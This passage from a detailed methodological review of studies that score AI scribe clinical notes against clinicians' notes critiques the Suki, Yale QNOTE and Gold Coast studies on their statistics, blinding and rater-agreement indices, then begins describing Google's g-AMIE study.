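They also ask researchers to define how much each aspect of quality matters. The modified PDQI-9 gives all ten items the same weight, so it can rank a dangerous draft above a safer one. The chest-pain draft with the invented "denies leg swelling" contains all 20 facts. A rater who noticed the invention might give it 3 for accuracy, 3 for freedom from hallucination and 5 for everything else, a total of 46. The 700-word draft that mentions the parking and the wedding invents nothing, but might get 2 for succinctness, 2 for organization, 3 for usefulness, 3 for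 comprehensibility and 5 for the other six items, a total of 40. The draft that could cause a clinician to miss a blood clot would score six points higher. Weights would help, though someone would have to justify them, and a separate count of dangerous errors would be easier to interpret.

They also call for documentation policies that put patient care ahead of billing requirements, and for patients to have a say in what counts as quality. They write that as many as two-thirds of patients refer to after-visit summaries to manage their health, so AI-assisted notes should be at a suitable reading level and contain what patients need. Otherwise, they worry, patients and clinicians could end up using separate AI scribes, with some loss of trust.

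Accuracy alone is a good reason to involve patients. The woman with chest pain, for example, would know immediately that nobody had asked about her legs. The PDQI-9 also defines thoroughness by the issues that matter to the patient, yet all 30 of the VHA's raters were clinicians.

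## Ninety-seven recorded real visits: the Suki comparison with specialists' notes

Suki, a company that sells an AI scribe, compared the scribe's notes with specialists' notes on 97 real visits and found almost no difference in total score. On the VHA's five acted visits, clinicians' notes had scored higher every time. Erin Palm and four co-authors published the Suki study in October 2025 as *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. All five list Suki among their affiliations and disclose commercial ties to it, and the company paid part of the publication fees.

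### How the comparison worked

Suki's staff screened 930 visits from the company's database for October 2024. They excluded recordings in which anyone said something that could identify the patient, visits shorter than a minute, visits not in English and recordings too poor to transcribe. Fewer than one visit in seven qualified. The final sample had 20 visits each from general medicine, pediatrics, orthopedics and cardiology, and 17 from obstetrics and gynecology.

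Suki's software drafted a note on each visit from an automatic transcript. One specialist in each field, who had not been at the visits, wrote a second note from the recording and the same transcript. Two clinicians from that field then scored both notes and could check them against the recording and transcript. The ten raters included residents and non-physician practitioners as well as fully qualified specialists.

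The study used a modified PDQI-9 with ten items, each scored from 1 to 5. This version drops "up-to-date" and adds fairness and appropriateness for the specialty. A separate yes-or-no question asks whether any inaccuracies are hallucinations.

| Item | AI notes | Specialists' notes | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 4.22 | 3.80 | +0.43 | <0.001 |
| Organized | 4.19 | 4.01 | +0.18 | 0.03 |
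| Comprehensible | 4.26 | 4.19 | +0.06 | 0.38 |
| Useful | 4.05 | 4.03 | +0.02 | 0.80 |
| Fair | 4.83 | 4.82 | +0.01 | 0.70 |
| Appropriate for specialty | 4.29 | 4.38 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Synthesized | 4.09 | 4.22 | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Accurate | 3.98 | 4.13 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Internally consistent | 4.31 | 4.47 | −0.16 | 0.004 |
| Succinct | 3.72 | 4.40 | −0.67 | <0.001 |
| Average | 4.20 | 4.25 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

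On a 50-point scale, the specialists' notes scored about 42.5 and the AI notes 41.9. The two largest differences probably both come from note length, since a longer note has room for more facts but takes longer to read. Without the succinctness item, the AI notes would have been slightly ahead, averaging 4.25 per item to the specialists' 4.23.

### Did the tests respect the pairing?

The analysis seems to have counted each visit twice. A footnote in the paper's preprint attributes the p-values in the table to a paired t test on 194 "head-to-head evaluations", which is twice the 97 visits. The methods section instead describes a t test for normally distributed data and a Mann–Whitney test for the rest. The Mann–Whitney test is for two independent groups, so it would have ignored the pairing between the two notes for each visit (the paired equivalent is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test).

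That test correctly pairs the two notes on each visit, but it treats the two raters' evaluations of the visit as independent. In the extreme case where both raters always saw the same difference between the notes, the p-value would rise from 0.05 to about 0.17 for accuracy and from 0.03 to about 0.12 for organization. The results for thoroughness and succinctness would almost certainly remain statistically significant.

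The paper also mentions a Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment for multiple comparisons. If the printed p-values are unadjusted, only thoroughness, succinctness and internal consistency pass it.

The p-value of 0.04 for the average score is harder to accept. The table implies that the differences on most items had a standard deviation of around one point. If the items had a correlation of even 0.3 with one another, the p-value for the average would be about 0.24. It would be 0.04 only if the ten items were almost unrelated, which is unlikely when the same person scores all of them after one reading. The analysis may have treated each item score as a separate observation. Whatever the correct p-value is, a gap of 0.05 points is too small to matter to a clinician.

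### Hallucinations in both kinds of note

Raters reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. The specialists' rate is surprisingly high, given that they had a recording and a transcript. Some of them may have written down what they assumed had happened, such as a normal heart examination that nobody described aloud. A rater can fairly call that a hallucination, although the assumption will often be correct.

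The study did not grade harm, so a wrong dose and a harmless embellishment count equally. Palm and colleagues give a p-value of 0.01 for the difference. An ordinary test for two independent groups of 194 gives the same p-value, so this comparison may have ignored the pairing. A McNemar test would account for the pairing, but it needs the number of discordant pairs, which the paper doesn't report.

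### Why raters preferred the notes that scored lower

Raters also gave an overall preference, choosing the AI note 89 times (47%) and the specialist's 74 times (39%), and liking both equally 26 times (14%). The published table lists the 26 under "Difference", but the preprint shows it is the number of ties. The real difference is 15, and a sign test on the 163 evaluations with a preference gives p = 0.27, even if each evaluation is treated as independent.

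The item scores favor one set of notes and the preferences favor the other, but both differences are small, so chance could explain the conflict. Another explanation is that succinctness makes up a tenth of the average score, however much the rater values it. A rater who values detail over brevity will mark a longer note down for length and still choose it.

Preferences also varied greatly with who had written the specialist's note. In obstetrics and gynecology, raters preferred the specialist's note 26 times and the AI note only six times. In the other four fields combined, they preferred the AI note by 83 to 48. The preprint reports that the obstetrician's notes averaged 4.75 out of 5, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate that person's skill from the demands of the specialty. Raters might have preferred the AI notes to those of another obstetrician. Only five specialists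 wrote the human notes, so the study provides little evidence about specialists in general.

A preference isn't a safety judgment either. The paper doesn't report how often raters chose a note in which they had found a hallucination.

### Could the raters tell which note was which?

Raters may still be able to tell which notes an AI wrote after the authors' names are removed. AI notes are often longer, and they tend to use complete sentences and repeat the same headings and stock phrases across visits. A busy specialist is more likely to write "CP x 1d, worse w/ stairs". The large difference in succinctness suggests that Suki's raters could see a difference in style.

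Researchers can hide some of these clues by putting both notes into one template, with the same headings, font and section order, and by expanding abbreviations by fixed rules. An assistant who doesn't score the notes should do this, and a second person should check that no facts have changed. Length is harder to disguise because cutting the longer note would change its thoroughness and succinctness, which the raters are supposed to judge.

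Researchers should therefore measure how well the blinding worked. After scoring each pair, raters guess which note came from software or answer "don't know", and the researchers report the guesses with the results. Someone guessing at random would get at least 15 of 20 pairs right only about 2% of the time. Raters who guess correctly aren't necessarily biased, but the result is suspect if the AI notes score well only among them. Raters guess after scoring because asking them earlier would encourage them to look for clues.

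Palm and colleagues don't report standardizing the notes' format or asking raters to guess who wrote them. They labelled the notes "Model 1" and "Model 2", so raters who believed both were software had no reason to side with a human colleague. But a figure caption identifies the AI notes as Model 1 and the specialists' as Model 2, which suggests that the labels stayed the same throughout. If so, a rater who recognized the software's style on one visit would have known which note was the AI's on every other visit. Shuffling the labels for each visit would have prevented this without any drawback.

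Recordings can also reveal who is speaking. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026) had raters listen to unedited audio of physicians from their own health network in Riyadh. The researchers chose raters from other specialties to make recognition less likely, but acknowledge that they could not guarantee complete blinding.

### Four ways to measure agreement

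Suki's study reports high agreement between raters, but its agreement index can be high even when the raters can't tell good notes from bad ones. In an invented example, raters A and B score ten notes and give nearly all of them a 4, while raters C and D score ten other notes and use the whole scale.

| Note | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
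| Rater B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rater C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

C and D clearly agree about which notes are good and which are poor, though they often differ by a point. A and B each single out one note as better than the rest, and they pick different notes. Four common indices describe the two pairs very differently:

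| Index | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 50% |
| r_WG | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Weighted kappa | −0.11 | 0.86 |
| Intraclass correlation | −0.13 | 0.88 |

Percent agreement is the share of notes that get the same score from both raters, including matches that happen by chance. Raters A and B each give 90% of notes a 4, so they would match on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

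Weighted kappa corrects for chance, as Krippendorff's alpha does, and is negative when raters agree less than expected by chance. In the version used here, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. For A and B, who use only two neighbouring scores, the weights make no difference, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = −0.11.

The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between notes. The version in the table is also lower when one rater is consistently harsher than the other. The little variation in A and B's scores comes from disagreement between them, so the estimate is slightly below zero.

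The r_WG index, which Palm and colleagues used, compares the raters' disagreement on each note with the disagreement expected if they picked scores at random from the whole scale:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the raters' scores for the note ÷ variance of random scores)

On a five-point scale, random scores have a variance of 2. Two raters who differ by one point have a variance of 0.5, so their r_WG is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. The table shows the average r_WG across the notes. The formula does not account for differences between notes.

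Palm and colleagues describe an r_WG above 0.7 as high agreement, so two raters could differ by a point on every note and still qualify. If the raters each tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5, they would average 0.875. The averages for the five specialties ranged from 0.68 in cardiology to 0.88 in orthopedics, and only orthopedics exceeded 0.875.

The hallucination question had an even higher average r_WG, 0.94, but the researchers didn't report which variance for random answers they used to calculate it. If they used 0.25, the variance for a yes-or-no item, the raters disagreed on about 6% of notes at most. If they kept the five-point scale's variance of 2, the raters disagreed on about 24%. Chance alone would produce disagreement on about 38%, given how often raters reported hallucinations.

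Real ratings often resemble A and B's. In the Riyadh study, 99% of scores were 4 or 5. Two raters gave identical scores for internal consistency on 87.3% of notes, yet kappa was −0.05. Khan and colleagues argue that when scores hardly vary, percent agreement is more meaningful because kappa and the intraclass correlation behave oddly. They are right that a low kappa doesn't prove the raters were careless, since the notes may all have deserved a 4 or 5, but we can't tell from those scores which notes were better. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, which also used PDQI items, reported exact matches in 62% of paired ratings and an average weighted kappa of 0.19.

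An intraclass correlation can also overstate how well raters agree if the researchers pool two kinds of text. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes advice, the single-rater correlation was 0.27 across all responses, but only 0.15 among the chatbot's responses and 0.05 among the clinicians'. The raters may have agreed mainly that one group was better than the other, rather than on which responses within a group were good.

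Average scores can differ reliably even when agreement is low. Over 97 visits, random disagreements partly cancel out, and a gap as large as the one in succinctness can still show up clearly. The scores are much less useful for identifying individual notes that need correction.

### Two ratings of 220 emergency notes

In *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested the PDQI-9 at an Australian emergency department. Physicians had written half of the 220 notes with a human scribe and half without. Two blinded raters from among the department's physicians and nurses scored each note. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.07, so one rater's score barely predicted the other's. One note got 18 out of 45 from one rater and 41 from the other.

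The nine items still had a high internal consistency of 0.93, meaning that a note scored well on one item usually scored well on the others. This makes it even less likely that Suki's ten items were nearly unrelated. However, consistency between items doesn't guarantee agreement between raters. When nine raters scored the same four notes, chosen by the researchers as examples of good and poor quality, the scores didn't reliably distinguish between them.

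The correlation was lower partly because some raters were stricter than others and different pairs of people scored different notes. Strictness matters less in a paired study such as Suki's, where the same rater scores both notes and any harshness cancels out. Palm and colleagues rightly make this argument about one of their cardiology raters, a "hard grader".

Walker's raters also had no training and no recording, and spent only two to four minutes on each note. One gave every note a 4 for accuracy because it was impossible to judge without having been at the visit. Suki's raters could check the recording, so they had a much better chance of agreeing about accuracy. Still, Palm and colleagues oddly cite Walker's paper as an example of adapting the PDQI-9 to a new setting, although Walker and colleagues concluded that the instrument had not shown reliability or validity for emergency notes.

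Suki has since criticized the instrument. In *The broken ruler* (2026), it reports a test on 84 pairs of notes by two versions of its AI. Two reviewers scoring the same note agreed no more often than chance, and on invented or incorrect facts they did not agree at all. This doesn't necessarily contradict the high r_WG values of 2025, because raters like A and B produce both high r_WG values and chance-level agreement. Suki adds in *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* that a data-formatting bug initially hid the worst disagreement.

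Suki now argues for checking notes sentence by sentence for specific errors. That is sensible, but raters can disagree about specific errors too. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) found only moderate agreement on which passages were hallucinated, based on just ten notes. Suki also has an interest in the outcome, since Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality* reports that the company is exploring its own rating method.

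### Eighteen pairs from an Australian hospital

The specialists in Suki's study wrote about patients they had never met, whereas *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* used notes by the clinicians who had seen the patients, at outpatient clinics on Australia's Gold Coast. Before a 16-week trial in 2024, an AI scribe ran silently in five clinics. Its unedited notes scored 37.06 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for the clinicians' own notes on the same 18 appointments.

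The paper gives no significance test or standard deviation for the 2.5-point difference. The difference would be significant in a paired t test if the standard deviation of the 18 differences was below about 5 points, which is plausible. But the notes came from only five clinics, so the 18 pairs are not fully independent. The physicians at those clinics had also volunteered to try the software early.

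The scoring is a bigger weakness. The paper's first author, a senior clinician on the project team, scored all 36 notes, and the paper mentions no blinding. With a single rater, there is no way to measure agreement. The reference standard was the AI scribe's own transcript. If the software misheard a dose, the transcript and the AI note would contain the same mistake, so the AI note would look accurate and a clinician's note with the correct dose would look wrong.

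Rating notes against a transcript also disadvantages clinicians who add information from the patient's record, which several told the researchers they do routinely. Such details can be essential to a good note, but raters can't verify them from the transcript alone.

The AI notes averaged 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination, an item the researchers didn't score for the clinicians' notes. During the trial that followed, clinicians used the software in 7,499 consultations, and 47% of those who answered a survey reported hallucinations, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings that no one had mentioned. The two findings are compatible because 18 notes are too few to reliably estimate the rate of errors that most notes don't contain.

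### Why did AI notes do better here than on acted visits?

The AI notes account for most of the difference between the Suki and VHA results. Human notes averaged 41.2 out of 50 across the VHA's five cases and 42.5 in Suki's study, while AI notes averaged 32.6 in the VHA's cases and 41.9 in Suki's study. The comparison is rough because the raters and two of the ten items differed, but it gives no sign that Suki did well by choosing weak human notes to compare against.

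The comparators were fairly similar anyway, since in both studies people wrote from a recording with no patient waiting. Suki's specialists also had a transcript, which should have helped them. The preprint concedes that the treating physician would probably have written a considerably better note given enough time.

Sound quality probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Four of the VHA's five recordings had noise, masks or accents, while Suki dropped recordings that its software could not transcribe. A clinic would still need notes for those visits. But sound quality doesn't explain the whole difference, because even without the noisy back-pain case, the VHA's AI notes trailed the human notes by 4.9 points, compared with about half a point in Suki's study.

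Suki's requirement that nobody mention identifying details may also have favoured short or simple visits. The paper doesn't compare the 126 eligible visits with the 804 others, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

Differences between raters are a less convincing explanation. Lenient raters would have raised the scores of both kinds of note, but the two studies differ mainly in the AI notes' scores. Raters who recognized the software's style and liked it could have raised the AI scores alone, and neither study rules this out. Fluent writing may also raise AI scores. The researcher Maxim Topaz told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently. Suki's raters had no list of facts to check against, so some of the AI notes' lead in thoroughness could come from fluent writing rather than more complete content.

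The results also depend on the product. Suki tested one scribe on visits from its own customers, and gave the software some information about the patient and clinician. The VHA averaged the scores of 11 scribes, probably versions several months older, and a few very poor ones could have pulled that average down. Scribes also differ in style. In the simulated visits that Brunner and colleagues studied, the AI notes scored highest for succinctness and lowest for thoroughness, the reverse of what Suki found. On the Gold Coast, the AI notes scored higher than the clinicians' on both. So "thorough but wordy" describes Suki's notes in late 2024 and can't be generalized to all AI notes.

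A sponsor has many ways to help its product without falsifying anything. Suki's team chose the visits, the human authors, the raters, the rating instrument and the agreement index. But they also published a lower total score and more hallucinations for their own software, which a purely promotional study would have avoided. The sponsor's influence is most worrying where the paper leaves out details, such as how the eligible visits differed from the rest and whether the raters recognized the software.

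Sound quality and the choice of product seem the most likely main causes. Researchers could test both by running the VHA's five recordings through Suki's software and Suki's 97 recordings through several competitors, then having the same raters score all the notes. The statistical doubts are easier to settle. The authors say they will share their raw data, so an outside analyst could average the two raters' scores for each visit and repeat every test with 97 observations.

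## The same student's note before and after seeing an AI draft: the Yale study

In the Suki study, only five specialists wrote the human notes, so one skilled obstetrician may have decided the result for a specialty. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing two notes by the same person. First-year medical students at Yale wrote a note on an acted visit, read an AI scribe's note on the same visit and then revised their own. Scores hardly changed, except that the score for the chief complaint (a short statement of why the patient came) seemed to fall.

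### How QNOTE scores each section

The raters used QNOTE, which divides a note into 12 elements. Three cover current symptoms (the chief complaint, the history of present illness and the review of systems), and five cover background (the problem list, past illnesses, medications, drug reactions, and social and family history). The other four are the physical findings, the assessment, the plan and the follow-up information. Raters judge each element on one to four components. *Electronic health records improve clinical note quality* (Burke, Sessums and colleagues, 2014) lists seven possible components: clear, complete, concise, current, organized, prioritized and sufficient information. Raters mark each component fully acceptable (100), partially acceptable (50) or unacceptable (0), and the element's score is the average of these marks.

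Scoring by element makes raters look at sections, such as the medication list, that they might skim when forming a general impression. Pertinent findings also affect the score. QNOTE's elements match the first 12 in *Quality of outpatient clinical notes* (Hanson, Stephens and colleagues, 2012), an interview study by some of the same researchers. That study lists "pertinent positives and negatives" under physical findings. At Yale, full credit for the history of present illness required pertinent findings, and full credit for the assessment required a prioritized list.

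A note can still score well when it lacks many pertinent findings. *Comparing audiovisual visit and in-person visit note quality* (Burke, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) scored the history on sufficient information, concision, clarity and organization. The three-sentence draft about the woman with chest pain has none of the pertinent negatives, but it could get 100 for concision, clarity and organization. If it got 50 for information, its history would average 87.5, the same as the Yale students' median.

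Reporting the components separately avoids this. *Impact of a medical scribe on clinical efficiency and quality* (Pozdnyakova Piersa, Laiteerapong and colleagues, 2021) used items drawn largely from QNOTE to compare 75 notes written with a human scribe and 75 written without one. Both kinds of note had an average total score of 15.6 out of 22, but 52% of the scribed notes got full marks for sufficient information in the history, compared with 33% of the unscribed notes. Of the unscribed notes, 92% got full marks for concision.

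The seven components don't include accuracy, although Vedadi and colleagues rate it in their modified version. The Yale paper doesn't mention giving raters the recordings. If a student had written "denies leg swelling" when nobody had asked about it, a rater might have given credit for a pertinent negative.

The main argument for using QNOTE is that raters agree with each other. In *QNOTE* (Burke, Hoang and colleagues, 2014), 16 physicians rated 300 notes on patients with diabetes, and their agreement was 0.82, compared with 0.24 for a single overall rating. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first figure is an intraclass correlation and the second is a kappa. The notes also varied a lot in quality, from handwritten ones that averaged 52 to recent electronic ones that averaged 80, which makes agreement easier.

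### From the exam to the hybrid note

The visit was part of an exam that all 104 first-year students took in May 2025. Each student took a full history from two actors and examined them, in back-to-back 45-minute sessions. They then had 48 hours to write a note on the second case, using any resources. The researchers ran the audio through Abridge, a commercial AI scribe. Forty-seven students volunteered to continue for a $25 meal voucher. After submitting their own note, they received the AI note and had another 48 hours to write a "hybrid" note based on both.

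Eight trained fourth-year students scored the notes, with the same rater scoring both notes in a pair. They left out two elements that the course materials didn't explicitly cover, the problem list and follow-up information. The researchers compared the remaining ten elements with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests.

| Element | Own note (mean) | Hybrid note (mean) | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
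| Chief complaint | 69.1 | 59.6 | −9.5 | 0.05 |
| History of present illness | 87.5 | 87.8 | +0.3 | 0.86 |
| Past medical history | 88.6 | 87.5 | −1.1 | 0.34 |
| Medications | 91.1 | 88.7 | −2.4 | 0.67 |
| Adverse drug reactions | 90.8 | 86.5 | −4.3 | 0.17 |
| Social and family history | 92.3 | 90.4 | −1.9 | 0.14 |
| Review of systems | 79.4 | 77.3 | −2.1 | 0.80 |
| Physical findings | 92.2 | 88.7 | −3.5 | 0.29 |
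| Assessment | 79.3 | 78.7 | −0.6 | 0.97 |
| Plan of care | 81.9 | 76.6 | −5.3 | 0.26 |

The average across the ten elements fell from 85.2 to 82.2. Nine elements declined, but the same person scored all of them in each note, so the declines are not independent evidence. Five students' averages each fell by at least 20 points, which accounts for at least 2.1 points of the 3-point decline.

The researchers did not score the AI notes, so the study measures what students did with an AI note but can't show whether that note was better or worse than their own.

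### One p-value of 0.05 in ten tests

The chief-complaint result depends on a few students' scores. Each chief complaint scored 0, 50 or 100. Fully acceptable ones fell from 21 to 16 and unacceptable ones rose from three to seven, a net loss of nine 50-point steps among 47 students. The paper doesn't list the individual changes, but if no score moved more than one step, a p-value of 0.05 is consistent with about 15 students' scores falling and six rising. If one of those 15 scores had stayed the same, p would have been about 0.08.

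If there were no true differences and the ten elements were independent, the chance of at least one false positive across the ten tests would be about 40%. The chance is probably somewhat lower here because the elements are correlated. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.005.

Talwalkar and colleagues decided not to adjust for multiple comparisons. They explain that each element was a distinct construct, specified in advance, and that they weren't testing a joint hypothesis, in which a significant result on any one element would have counted as an effect on notes in general. Their argument is reasonable, since someone who wanted to know only about chief complaints would have needed one test, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. But they single out the chief complaint in the abstract because it changed the most, and picking the most extreme of ten results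 raises the risk of a false positive, which corrections are meant to control.

The AI notes provide better evidence than the p-value. One of the researchers read them afterwards and found that 39 of the 47 did not mention in the chief complaint how long the symptoms had lasted, which QNOTE requires for full credit. For the woman with chest pain, such a note would say "chest pain" instead of "chest pain since yesterday", and a student could easily have copied the shorter version. The researcher was not blinded and was trying to explain a known result, but checking whether a line mentions duration takes little judgment.

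The researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the students who lost points were the ones who had dropped the duration, and whether scores fell for the eight students whose AI notes included it. The paper reports neither result.

Even if the decline is real, it may not matter much to patients. The chief complaint is very short (it averaged 5.3 words in physicians' in-person notes in the 2026 study by Burke and colleagues), and the AI note may have given the duration in the history just below. The omission was so consistent that Talwalkar and colleagues suspect it came from the scribe's built-in instructions. If so, the company could fix it, and until then students could learn to add the duration themselves.

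### Little room for improvement

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that an improvement can't show up. At least half of the volunteers' own notes scored 100 for past medical history, medications, adverse drug reactions and physical findings. Those scores could only stay the same or fall, however useful the AI note was. The ceiling effect doesn't explain the chief-complaint result, since 26 of the 47 students had room to improve there.

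The notes may have had room to improve despite their high scores. Experienced physicians' in-person notes averaged 86.5 in the 2026 study, which scored four elements, and it would be surprising if first-year students wrote almost as well. The students had two days to write, and the raters may have judged them by what they expected of first-years. Checking the notes against a list of the facts in each case might have revealed omissions that the QNOTE scores didn't reflect.

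Using volunteers probably made the ceiling effect worse. Their own notes averaged almost five points more than those of the 57 students who didn't volunteer, and their scores varied less on every element. For medications, the standard deviation was 13 among volunteers and 28 among the others. This suggests that many of the weakest writers, who had the most to gain, stayed out of the study. The researchers describe the two groups' scores as similar, and none of the ten differences between them was statistically significant, but a lack of significant differences doesn't show that the groups were equivalent.

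### Why the weakest notes improved

Nine of the 12 volunteers whose own notes scored lowest improved with the hybrid note, while eight of the 12 whose notes scored highest declined. Much the same pattern could appear even if the AI notes had no effect, so it doesn't show that AI notes help weak writers and hold back strong ones.

The reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Every score depends partly on luck, such as whether the rater is in a bad mood or overlooks a sentence, so the lowest-scoring group contains both weak notes and decent notes that scored low by chance. When someone scores the group again, the bad luck mostly doesn't repeat, and the average rises.

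Suppose the average note scores 85 both times and the correlation between first and second scores is 0.6. A group that averaged 65 the first time is 20 points below the mean, and about 60% of that gap is likely to persist, so its second average would be about 73. A group that averaged 95 would fall to about 91. If the scores were normally distributed, about three-quarters of the bottom quartile would rise and three-quarters of the top quartile would fall, or roughly nine of the 12 students in each group. These numbers are almost the same as the nine and eight at Yale.

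But a hybrid note isn't a completely fresh attempt. If a student forgot the allergies in the first note, the second will omit them too unless the AI note prompts a correction. Most of the luck would therefore have to come from raters scoring similar text differently on two occasions, and the study didn't measure how often they did. If the raters were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.9, luck alone would raise the scores of about seven of the bottom 12, and nine or more would improve about a quarter of the time.

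In the abstract they first submitted, Talwalkar and colleagues reported that nine of the 12 weakest students improved. They left this figure out of the published abstract but still wrote that AI scribes could help lower-performing students in particular. In the paper, they warn about regression to the mean and a ceiling effect, but also note that economists have found that generative AI helps low performers most. They may be right about lower-performing students, but these 12 students provide almost no evidence for it.

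A control group would have helped a lot. The researchers could have asked some of the other students to revise their notes without seeing an AI note. If the weakest of these students had improved just as often, revising a note and having it rated again would be enough to explain the gains.

### Does a similar score mean no harm?

Talwalkar and colleagues conclude that, among students who already wrote good notes, there was "no detriment to clinical reasoning", but the results are too imprecise to rule out a detriment, at least for the plan of care.

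The paper gives no confidence intervals for the differences, but the standard deviations allow a rough estimate. If the correlation between a student's two scores is 0.5, the 95% interval for the history of present illness is about −4 to +4.5 points, which is fairly reassuring because the history depends heavily on pertinent findings. For the plan, the interval is about −12 to +2. The plan has four components, so a loss of 12.5 points would mean that a typical student dropped one step on one of them. The researchers would have needed to decide in advance how large a loss was acceptable, and the number of first-year students limited the sample size anyway.

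The paper also doesn't report how much students changed their notes. A student who fixed one line and resubmitted the rest would get a similar score whatever the quality of the AI note. Large revisions whose gains and losses cancelled out would produce the same average, but would mean something quite different for teaching.

QNOTE scores the text, not the thinking behind it. A student who copied a sensible, prioritized list of diagnoses from the AI note could score well for assessment without having reasoned about the patient. Ten of the 47 students agreed that regular use of AI notes might make it harder to learn to write good notes, which a single exercise can't test.

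### Raters who knew the students' names

The researchers didn't tell raters that some notes were paired or that AI was involved. Raters received the two notes in a pair in separate emails, and nothing marked either as the hybrid. But they knew which student had written each note, because the scoring was part of the course.

Each rater scored about 19 notes, including about six pairs by the same student on the same patient. The two notes in a pair probably shared many sentences, so a rater could easily have realized that one was a revision. The paper doesn't report asking raters which notes they thought were revisions.

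A rater who recognized two notes as the same student's could have been biased in either direction. One who remembered giving the first version 87.5 might have given the second the same score without reading it closely, which would hide real changes. Another might have scored the second higher on the assumption that a revision must be better. Liking or disliking a student is less of a problem, because it affects both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. An administrator could have prevented most of this bias by replacing names with codes and spacing out the two notes.

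Having one rater score both notes also cancels out differences in strictness between raters, but it leaves no second opinion on any note. The researchers aimed for an intraclass correlation of at least 0.80 during training, but the paper doesn't report what they achieved. They could apparently calculate agreement only from the three sample notes that all eight raters scored, which the course director had chosen as examples of good, middling and poor work. Raters who agree on those may still disagree about whether a good note has become slightly worse.

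### Writing first or starting from a draft

The Yale students wrote their own notes before seeing the AI's, whereas a clinician with an AI scribe usually starts from the draft. Talwalkar and colleagues had the students write first as a "cognitive forcing" strategy, which makes people reach their own judgment before they see a computer's. This is a sensible precaution for beginners, but it makes the results a poor guide to ordinary use.

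If an AI draft fails to mention that the woman with chest pain was not breathless, a student who has already written this down can compare the two notes and keep it, but a clinician who starts from the draft has to remember it unprompted. At Yale, 26 of the 47 students agreed that the AI note left out important details, and having their own notes beside it must have made the gaps easier to see. Omissions could therefore do more harm in practice than they did in the study. The benefits could also be larger, because a clinician who starts from a draft avoids writing the whole note, while the Yale students did extra work.

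The fixed order also makes it hard to tell whether the AI note caused a change in score. The hybrid note always came later, so the change could instead come from a second look at the case or from faded memories of the visit.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 clinicians diagnosing written cases to see an AI system's opinion either before or after giving their own. Scores averaged 85% with the AI first and 82% with the clinician first, a non-significant difference in a trial designed to detect a gap of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it, so following its lead was usually a good idea, despite concerns about people relying too heavily on computers. The result could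 be different when clinicians start from a clinical note with important omissions.

Talwalkar and colleagues recommend randomized trials that compare AI-first and human-first workflows, with several baseline notes per student. Averaging them would make it less likely that a student is classed as a weak writer because of one unlucky score.

The Yale exam would suit such a trial well because each student sees two patients but has to write up only one. Students could instead write up both, one from scratch and the other starting from an AI draft. The researchers would randomize which patient gets which method and which note comes first. Each student would still be compared with themselves, and a draft about one patient couldn't remind them of facts about the other. The two cases might differ in difficulty, but about half the class would use each method on each case, so that difference would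 largely cancel out in the average.

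## When the AI also interviews the patient: Google's g-AMIE study

Google's g-AMIE (guardrailed Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) chooses its own questions, whereas a clinician chose them in the studies of AI scribes. It interviews the patient by text chat without giving a diagnosis or advice, then drafts a SOAP note and a message to the patient for a physician to check. In July 2025, Vedadi and colleagues compared its interviews and notes with those of clinicians working under the same rules. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

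### Why one score isn't enough

A note pre-filled from an AI interview can lose a fact at two points. The AI may never ask about it, or it may hear the answer and leave it out of the note. Each step needs its own score:

- Interview coverage = relevant facts elicited ÷ relevant facts in the case
- Note completeness = elicited facts recorded ÷ relevant facts elicited

Multiplying the share of relevant facts the interviewer elicits by the share of those facts the note records gives the share that reaches the next clinician. Suppose a case contains ten relevant facts, and one interviewer elicits eight and records six. The note is 75% complete, and the next clinician gets 60% of the facts. If another interviewer elicits four and records all four, the note is 100% complete, but the next clinician gets only 40%. An evaluator who only checked the notes against their transcripts would prefer the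 second interviewer.

### Sixty cases, each acted three times

A laboratory that produces clinical skills exams wrote 60 cases. Half covered conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently. Each case came with the correct diagnosis, the right next steps and a list of ten "red flag" symptoms to ask about. A red flag is a pertinent positive if the patient has it and usually a pertinent negative if the patient doesn't.

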